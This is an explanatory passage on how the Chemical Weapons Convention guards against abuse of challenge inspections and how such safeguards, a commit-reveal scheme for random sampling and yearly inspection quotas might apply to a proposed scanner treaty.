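The Chemical Weapons Convention has several safeguards against the misuse of inspections. A request must name the site and give the evidence behind the suspicion. The executive council can stop an inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Citizens of the requesting and inspected states can't join the inspection team, and the team may not keep irrelevant material. Afterwards, the council examines whether the request was an abuse and, if so, whether the requesting state should pay some of the costs.

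The vote would not work in the two-member executive council that Scher and colleagues propose. The convention bars both the requesting and the inspected state from voting, so if the United States asked to inspect a Chinese plant, neither member could vote. A scanner treaty would need a panel of other states to make this decision.

Routine sampling needs protection too, because inspectors could claim to choose lots at random while concentrating on one customer's wafers. To keep either side from steering the choice, the inspectorate and the foundry could each commit to a random number, then reveal both and use the sum to pick the lots.

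States may also be too reluctant to use challenge inspections. No state requested one in the chemical convention's first 24 years, although the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) shows that its staff still prepare for them. Earlier steps, such as asking for clarification, seem easier to use. According to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, several members have done so about an alleged secret stock of chlorine weapons in Sudan. A scanner treaty could give each state a small yearly quota of challenge inspections, so that requesting one would seem more routine and less like an accusation.
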